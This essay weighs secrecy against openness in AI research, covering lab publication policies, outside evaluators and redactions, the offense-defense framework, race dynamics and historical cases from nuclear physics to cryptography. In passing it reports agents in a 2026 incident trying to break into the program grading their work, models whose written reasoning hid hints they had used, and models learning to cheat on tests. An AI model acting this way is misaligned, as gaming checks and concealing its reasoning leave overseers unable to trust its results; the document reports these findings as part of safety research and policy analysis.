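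In mid-2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki suggests that the stricter publication rules may have made the company less appealing. Staff also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which is also secretive about training, so the publication rules can hardly be the whole explanation.

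DeepMind has also faced complaints about what it tells the public. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no model card, which describes how a model was built and tested. A six-page version followed three weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported, although Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. In November 2026, employees protested against contracts that banned them for life from criticizing the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google said it doesn't apply the ban to former employees and had removed it for new hires, but staff wanted the old contracts changed too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among London staff. Such clauses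 don't cover research papers themselves, but they could discourage a researcher from revealing that the company had suppressed one.

**Meta** was the most open of the large American developers until 2025. Its report on Llama 3 runs to about 90 pages and covers topics from data filtering to the 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Llama 4 came with downloadable weights but no comparable report. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without public weights. Meta also had a commercial reason for the change, because it was trying to catch up with its competitors.

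**The leading Chinese developers** now publish the most detailed accounts of how to train a large model. DeepSeek's report on V3 explains how the company saved memory, used low-precision arithmetic and divided the work among its chips. A peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, with details that the preprint had left out. Moonshot AI described the optimizer that kept training stable for Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model. But Chinese companies seldom release their training data, and Alibaba, which releases the weights of most of its Qwen models, withheld those of its largest, Qwen3-Max. Developers who are behind can gain users and recruits by publishing, and they have less to protect. Chinese companies might well become more secretive if they took the lead.

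Developers who publish a model's weights may still withhold part of how they trained it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases the code and training data for its OLMo models as well as the weights, but these models are well behind the most advanced ones.

### Commercial secrecy and secrecy for safety

A company would keep a powerful training method secret whether it wanted to protect its profits or to avoid speeding up a dangerous race, so outsiders can't tell its motive from the secrecy alone. A company may also have both motives, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details of GPT-4.

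Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from what it publishes to its own disadvantage than from what it withholds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about profit. A safety-minded company would keep a method secret 95% of the time, and a profit-minded one 90%. Learning that the company has kept the method secret raises the probability that it is safety-minded from 50% to only 51%. But suppose the company publishes something that helps the public judge the danger and also helps its competitors. If a safety-minded company would do this 30% of the time and a profit-minded one 5%, the probability rises to 86%.

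What a company withholds still indicates its motive when only one motive makes sense. A paper showing that Gemini performed worse than a competitor seems unlikely to bring superintelligence closer, so if DeepMind held such papers back, safety is a poor explanation. A fixed six-month delay also looks more commercial than protective, because a commercial advantage fades as competitors catch up, while a dangerous method is no safer after six months unless somebody uses the time to prepare.

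### Who decides what evaluators may publish?

Outside evaluators could in principle examine secret material and publish only their conclusions about it. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence days later. Both companies offered evaluators the kind of access an employee has. A letter backed by the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then set conditions for such arrangements, as The News International reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

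Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another source said that information the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

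*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. The account of the negotiations comes from unnamed sources, but the companies' own replies confirm that they wanted some control.

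A week after those talks, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

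The first large test came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

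An earlier review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had gone more smoothly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to the conclusions. That review covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, while the October assessment covered how fast AI was improving Anthropic's own research. Evidence about that improvement is likely to reveal which methods work, so it is especially hard to publish without helping competitors.

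METR's access to a confidential Anthropic report let it correct the public account of how much AI had sped up the company's research. In August Anthropic stated publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public would probably not have learned of the difference if no outsider had read both versions.

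Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including an uncertain estimate that most of the recent acceleration came from using AI in research. But it refused to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

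White's two reasons are nearly the same. Information that would help other developers move faster is commercially sensitive for that reason, and anyone who fears a race also has grounds to keep it secret. Even someone who read the full report might not be able to tell which concern mattered more to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's decision to publish its loss record

OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss in November. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration", because competitors can use the figures to see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he judged the need for shared safety standards more urgent. Raschka praised the release as "great and rare transparency". Within two days, Cotra and Denain had used the figures for 13 models to identify an acceleration that outsiders couldn't have measured before.

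The disclosure hurt OpenAI somewhat by showing competitors that large gains in pretraining were possible again, which may encourage them to invest more in it, but it didn't reveal which methods produced the gains. OpenAI also stood to benefit, since the record advertised its progress and supported a standard it had designed. The disclosure is therefore better evidence of concern for safety than silence would have been, but weaker evidence than if OpenAI had published something that only helped others.

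It also put pressure on competitors. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other frontier developers to publish their own figures or, in Anthropic's case, to explain why the measure was poor. He thought the numbers didn't need to be comparable between companies at first, because the trend within each company matters most. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, also without the methods behind it.

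## What would be lost by closing the research?

OpenAI's loss record shows that openness can let outsiders see what is coming. With access to a laboratory's research, they can also catch its mistakes, look for dangers in its models, and turn its methods into medicines and products. Openness also keeps a few companies or governments from monopolizing the knowledge. But a published method also helps people who want more powerful AI as fast as possible.

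### Checking for errors

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published formulas for dividing training compute between a larger network and more data. Given ten times more compute, they advised making the network 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Other developers followed this advice and built networks that were too large for their data. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that the network and the data should each grow by about 3.2 times. Its Chinchilla model outperformed one four times as large that was trained with the same compute. Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI recovered data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and showed that one of its three estimates of the best split was also wrong.

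DeepMind's own staff had missed that last mistake, which is a good argument for having many readers. But the 2022 correction, the Chinchilla scaling that Gundlach and colleagues credit with a factor of 3.7, was also a considerable advance in capabilities. Anyone who wants slower progress has to count much of this error-checking as a drawback.

Checking claims about safety is more clearly useful, and it doesn't always require publication. METR corrected Anthropic's public account of its research speed after reading a confidential report. But a few evaluators under contract can't replace thousands of readers, and the company decides what the evaluators may make public.

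### Who gains more from a publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether publishing a result will do more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent the misuse. They first consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing of it from one another. If not, the effect of publication depends on whether they would read and understand the paper, and whether they have whatever else they need to use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who could apply a result but not discover it.

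Publication also helps defenders little if they already knew about the problem or would soon have found it. If it tells them something new, its value depends on how many people will start working on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Researchers often justify publishing a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside when deciding whether to publish and ask which choice they would want the whole field to make.

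Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, is a good test case. The framework mainly covers deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to careless use of a technology. In this case, the "attacker" is a developer who makes a model much more capable without making it safe.

Smaller groups learned more from DeepSeek's R1 paper than the leading laboratories did, since some of those laboratories already had similar methods. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a number game, using a small open model and about $30 worth of computing. Building a rival to R1 would also have required a strong pretrained model and many more chips. For developers without those resources, DeepSeek's downloadable weights were more useful than the paper.

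Safety researchers also benefited, because anyone could read R1's full reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and checked whether models' written reasoning mentioned using them. R1's reasoning mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where it had used one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25%. This was an early warning that developers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal what it is doing.

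The DeepSeek-R1 paper probably added little danger at the frontier, helped less advanced developers train reasoning models, and gave safety researchers useful material. That research has not produced a complete defence against cheating. A model rewarded for passing tests may still learn to cheat on them, and developers can only reduce the problem with better tests and monitoring.

A remaining breakthrough could be what Shevlane and Dafoe call an "Einstein case", a discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could make. Publishing it would help even the most capable readers, because they would not have found the result themselves. In AI, the biggest benefit would go to the laboratories with the most chips, which R1's paper helped least.

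### Why software flaws are a poor guide

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, it called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that means telling a software company about a flaw privately, then publishing it once the company has had time to fix it. OpenAI's critics also cited computer security practices. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped build a copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher of Salesforce first argued that such models weren't dangerous, and later that their dangers were a reason to publish them.

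Publicly disclosing flaws works well for software because a company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so keeping them secret protects users only briefly.

| | Typical software flaw | R1's training method |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers or careless developers find it alone? | Often | Leading laboratories could, most others couldn't |
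| What else do they need? | Sometimes only a short program | A strong base model and many chips for frontier results |
| Is there a defence? | Usually a complete fix | Partial ones, such as monitoring |
| How does the defence spread? | Automatic updates | Each developer has to adopt it |

Disclosure has worked less well in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only full remedy was to replace the locks by hand, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is worse still, since it helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour protect itself.

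People who misuse AI often exploit habits that others can't easily change. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Software that detects AI output helps somewhat, but attackers can train their models to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the economic and scientific benefits of publication, which could still outweigh the harm.

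### Openness can tighten a race

The framework also leaves out structural risks such as military instability, and R1's largest effect may have been structural. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and many Americans took the model as proof that China was close behind.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. For the period around the arrival of advanced AI, he favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, but warned that sharing code and science, and possibly capabilities, could narrow the gap between competitors. The leader might then be unable to use any safety method that causes a delay or limits performance.

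Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead and needs four months to make its next system safe. It can do the work and still finish first. But if publishing its methods has cut its lead to one month, the same work would put it three months behind.

A six-month lead is a reason for secrecy only if the leader would use the time well. A careless leader would waste it, and a closer competitor might at least deny that leader a monopoly. The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom noted that faster progress may be better for people alive today, who would otherwise die before its benefits arrive, while future generations have more to gain from safety.

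Even knowing how far ahead others are can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can each gain speed by giving up some safety. The more the teams know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much safety it must sacrifice to win. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. Real companies can, though they can hardly agree on a shared limit like Pachocki's without knowing something about one another's capabilities.

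### What the public can know

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) makes the most detailed case for publishing what models can do. Christiano had founded the research centre whose evaluation team later became METR. He wrote the essay at the team's request but spoke only for himself. He proposes publishing test tasks, results, descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. The proposal doesn't cover new training methods.

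Companies that underestimate their own models take too few precautions, and governments tend to act only after they see what AI can do. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding what models can do could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He expected faster progress to add much less risk, because the people pushing hardest for better models already know roughly what the models can do and are short of chips and trained staff, so the information mostly helps outsiders. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits at five to ten times the harms. At that ratio, a 20% reduction in risk would come with a 2–4% increase from faster progress.

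An argument about timing makes the cost seem smaller still. If investors learn early how good AI is, developers use up easy improvements sooner and have fewer left for later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also thought a day with very powerful models was worth about twice as much to safety researchers as a day in 2023. Measured in 2023 days, the net effect is

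−1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.

At the ends of his range, the result is a loss of 1 day or a gain of 0.8 days. The result depends heavily on a number nobody has measured. Companies have also since invested so much in agents that fewer easy improvements probably remain.

The case for not worrying about faster agents has also weakened since 2023. Christiano considered agents built from language models unusually safe because they work in steps that people can read. He thought they might become as useful as people before they seriously exploited flaws in their goals. But in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents tried to break into the program that graded their work. The case for telling the public about such failures is at least as strong as it was in 2023.

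OpenAI's loss record fits Christiano's account fairly well, because it informed the public without giving competitors the methods. Full openness about research would give the public more, since people can't hold a laboratory accountable for a project they have never heard of. But most people don't need the training method to know that a model is dangerous.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

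The same research often serves both safety and capabilities. This complicates the policy Carlini describes at Anthropic, which is to publish all safety research and keep the rest private. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. They wanted a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. Five years later, OpenAI applied the idea to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The technique helped make ChatGPT possible.

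Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, has a similar problem because its explanations can quickly become design tools. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a small test based on this finding to design H3, a network layer meant to compete with the transformer's. H3 did not replace the transformer.

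Nate Soares of MIRI supports interpretability research but thinks some of its results may have to stay private. He argues that a field successful enough to make a real difference to safety will probably find major capability improvements first. He suggests a network of researchers from several organisations who would share results freely among themselves and promise not to use what they learn to advance AI capabilities.

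Soares concedes that closing interpretability research would slow it and make it harder for the field to grow, and growth matters because many people can advance the work step by step. He also concedes that public sharing could shorten the time until powerful AI and still improve the odds of a good outcome, though he suspects that it wouldn't. When he made the argument, he guessed that the field wasn't yet close to results that would greatly improve capabilities. He considered it much more important to stop people from publishing plain capabilities research, and admitted that he had no good solution for the overlap between interpretability and capabilities research.

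The proposed network would have to stay small to keep a secret. If each of 20 members had an independent 1% chance per year of passing on a sensitive result, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 18%. With 200 members, it would be about 87%. But 20 people are a poor substitute for an open field. Researchers could reasonably publish interpretability work by default and hold back the rare results that point directly to a better training method, provided someone other than the author helps judge which results those are.

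### Medicine and economic growth

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much medical research can gain from openness. The company released the model's code in 2021 and then a free database of more than 200 million predicted structures. When it described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code, more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, in part because they couldn't test the results or build on them. DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later, after other groups had built similar models.

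Governments could restrict general-purpose AI and leave specialised systems like AlphaFold alone. That would preserve many of the medical benefits, but not all, because specialised systems borrow general methods. AlphaFold 2, for example, depends on attention, the core mechanism of the transformer. DeepMind belongs to Google, so it would have had access to the mechanism even if Google had never published it, but the University of Washington team that built a competing system, RoseTTAFold, might not have.

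AI companies admit that the largest benefits are still to come. In August Amodei wrote that AI companies including Anthropic "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A supporter of restriction can take this to mean that we would lose little today by delaying, while someone who expects cures from more capable models will see each year of delay as a great loss.

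About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay costs 6 million lives. Set against a world population of about 8.2 billion, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of human extinction by

6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points,

counting only people alive today. If AI would prevent every death, the figure is 0.7 points. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate that the risk exceeds 10%, a delay has to remove only a small part of it to be worthwhile. For someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that a delay would merely pass the lead to somebody less careful, the lives are lost for nothing. The value of the medicine matters less to this disagreement than whether the delay makes anyone safer.

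### Who would hold the knowledge?

A laboratory that keeps a breakthrough secret, and perhaps its government, could use it to dominate markets, elections or other countries, and outsiders might not know why they had become so powerful. A ban on the research avoids this danger as long as everyone obeys it, because nobody has the method. The risk of concentrated power is therefore a stronger argument against secrecy than against a ban.

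A ban may protect the companies that lead with existing methods. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that the AI industry was already likely to become less competitive, because the supply chain, the economics of development and the belief that bigger is better all favour established companies. A method that learned from far less data with far fewer chips could give newcomers their best chance of catching up. Banning the search for such a method would leave AI a technology that only the richest companies can afford to develop.

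Publication doesn't spread power evenly. If a method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, the company with the most chips gains most from reading about it. Publishing such a method would give it perhaps ten owners instead of one. That would help protect against a single company or state taking control, but each owner would decide separately whether to go ahead.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

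Amodei's September essay turned the worry about concentration into a public dispute. He had asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that competing companies could discuss how to slow down together. Without one, an agreement between them to hold back their products could look like a cartel.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they thought they needed to, but not to ask for anything in return. 凤凰网, citing a Bloomberg interview, reports that Sacks called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic and said the request felt like bargaining. He accepted transparency and audit standards, provided the auditors were truly independent. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that he wanted to discipline the companies through product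 liability instead of official approval. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had also argued that companies should face lawsuits for unsafe models.

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also opposed a coordinated slowdown. On 14 September, Trump called the campaign politically motivated during a phone call that Nvidia's Jensen Huang took on stage. These critics have their own interests, since Meta was trying to catch up and Nvidia sells the chips.

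EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a commentary from the same week, lists what the leaders might gain. Expensive safety standards and chip export limits could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. A voluntary slowdown might put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It would also let the companies recoup their spending and give them a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving.

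The last suggestion is less plausible now, since OpenAI's figures show its pretraining loss falling much faster in 2026 than before. The others are harder to dismiss. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes the general danger as regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself. Two economists had raised similar doubts before Amodei's essay, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. Francesco Bianchi of Johns Hopkins University found it convenient for a market leader to ask for a freeze. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics thought that frightening people about models with downloadable weights would lead to a rule allowing only "trusted developers".

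Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026), a newsletter item from August, reports Amodei's reply that the laws Anthropic supports exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training spending, and so slow only the leaders. That is a good reply for rules about finished frontier models. A rule can also be right for other reasons even if a company profits from it, and Anthropic's six-week delay, however small its effect, applied to Anthropic first.

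Limiting rules to the largest developers works less well when the rules restrict research. A remaining breakthrough could come from a start-up like Oak Lab, which would fall below the threshold. A law that exempts such companies misses some of the people most likely to find the missing idea, but if it covers them, the established companies may face fewer challengers. Product liability doesn't solve this problem, because it applies when a product harms someone, and a laboratory can publish a method or use it internally without selling anything.

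## How have other sciences restricted dangerous research?

Scientists and governments have often had to deal with dangerous results long before anyone had a product to sell. Nuclear physicists hid measurements from Germany, molecular biologists postponed experiments, and virologists and cryptographers argued with government bodies over what to publish. In late 2026 AI companies faced a similar decision when their models found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

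### Nuclear physics, 1939–40

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms with neutrons in Berlin. If each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. On 2 February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists keep any evidence of these extra neutrons out of the journals.

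Joliot's group found the extra neutrons and published in *Nature* in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working at Columbia University, had similar results. They sent papers to a journal but asked the editor to hold them. At the end of March a colleague cabled Paris with a definite proposal for joint secrecy. Joliot's group replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. After a further exchange Joliot decided to publish, and the Americans released their papers too. On 22 April the French group estimated that each split released 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two chemists in Hamburg, told the German War Office that a new explosive of enormous power might be possible.

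Szilard had more success in 1940, when Fermi agreed to withhold his measurement showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons, though he thought secrecy was absurd. The result meant that a reactor might run on ordinary uranium and graphite. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded in 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project therefore relied on heavy water from Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked. Fermi had a graphite reactor running in Chicago by December 1942. It is hard to say how much his silence hindered the German project. Some German scientists suspected that the graphite was impure, army officials thought purer graphite would cost too much, and the project had many other problems.

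American physicists still had no general rule for withholding sensitive papers. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the discovery of element 93, a step towards the discovery of plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organised a committee to which journal editors sent sensitive papers. Authors who agreed to wait could still get credit, because journals printed many of the papers after the war with the original date of receipt. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted a paper on the discovery of plutonium, and it appeared in 1946.

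Secrecy kept these details out of print for about five years, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped appearing in American journals. From this he inferred that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

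In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody knew whether either kind was dangerous. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California.

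The scientists at Asilomar replaced the pause with a scale of precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments were not to go ahead. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. As experiments failed to produce the feared harm, the NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978 and had removed most of them by the early 1980s. Researchers did not keep their results secret while they were holding back experiments.

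The pause on recombinant DNA research lasted only about seven months and came before most of the commercial interest. By 1978 several teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. Researchers working with Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which largely kept them clear of the strictest NIH guidelines. A Harvard team that used natural genetic material had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where it failed. Genentech won, partly because of how the NIH had defined the restricted work.

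The Asilomar meeting also did not address deliberate misuse. Soviet scientists attended at about the time their government was starting a large secret programme to apply modern biology to weapons, and the scientists' voluntary agreement did nothing to stop it.

### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

By early 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They wanted to find out whether the virus could cause a pandemic and which genetic changes health officials should look for. The NIH had funded both teams.

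The papers went to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. It had no power to stop the papers, but both journals waited. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted about a year.

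In March 2012 the board read revised versions and reversed its advice, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's airborne virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had supposed, and members heard more about how the results could help officials monitor outbreaks. The board had wanted to limit the full details to health officials and researchers who needed them, but nobody had a workable system for choosing those people or keeping the information among them. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the final paper abroad.

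*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the board's advice delayed them by about half a year. The main finding had been public since September 2011, when Fouchier described it at a conference. Other virologists therefore knew the result was possible even without the detailed methods.

The US government has since relied mainly on its control of funding. It stopped paying for some of this research in 2014, resumed in 2017 with a special review that covered only a handful of projects, and adopted a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make a pathogen more harmful, and told the White House science office to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The deadline passed without a replacement, and federally funded laboratories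 entered 2026 still under the pause and without the rules meant to follow it. The order also asked for a plan to cover research that the government doesn't fund, which has always been the largest gap in the American system.

### Cryptography and the NSA, 1974–89

In 1974 IBM cryptographers who were designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful new way to attack ciphers. They made their own cipher resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, which both makes and breaks codes, kept the method secret. Designers elsewhere didn't know they needed the same defence until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method in Israel and published it in 1990, about 16 years later.

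Academic cryptography grew quickly after Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper on public-key encryption. The next year, an NSA employee wrote a private letter warning the organisers of a conference that presenting such work might violate export law. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two inventions, but withdrew the orders after a public outcry. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked universities to discuss a compromise.

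In 1981, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review of cryptography papers. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would hear disputes. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, who had received a secrecy order himself, dissented. Many researchers took part, and the agency seldom asked for changes.

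The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers depended on authors who were willing to cooperate and had few other places to publish. By the late 1980s cryptography had its own international association and conferences, and banks and software companies wanted strong encryption. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and the agency could not retrieve it. Voluntary review faded, though export controls on encryption software lasted longer.

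### The AI discoveries of 2026

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, beginning in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that their models were advancing faster than expected at mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

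Before any official announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that reliable sources had told him of a major advance in code-breaking at AI laboratories, according to 字母榜's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026). On 2 December NSA officials and two other federal offices confirmed that companies had reported such discoveries, and urged industry and government to upgrade their security quickly.

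The most detailed first-hand account is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had existed all along, because they are in the underlying mathematics, and they don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

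In the same weeks, Anthropic handled another set of code-breaking results differently. On 16 November it sent several cryptographers its research on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, and on 30 November it published the papers. The same day, an expert body called the Cryptography Incident Review Group released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which concluded that the new attack fell far short of compromising the current standards and recommended continuing the move to them. Two weeks of private review were enough for results that posed no immediate threat. The companies haven't said what would have to happen before they publish the withheld findings.

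The review group's 21 members come from universities and companies in several countries and serve in a personal capacity. The group advises on how to disclose a break, inform the people affected and prepare for future ones. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, drew attention to the group in late November but stressed that it was independent of the company. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, notes that the group's website did not specify how it would choose incidents to review or whether it had any formal authority. The group has asked AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Information about resistant systems and effort could be useful to the public without revealing a weakness.

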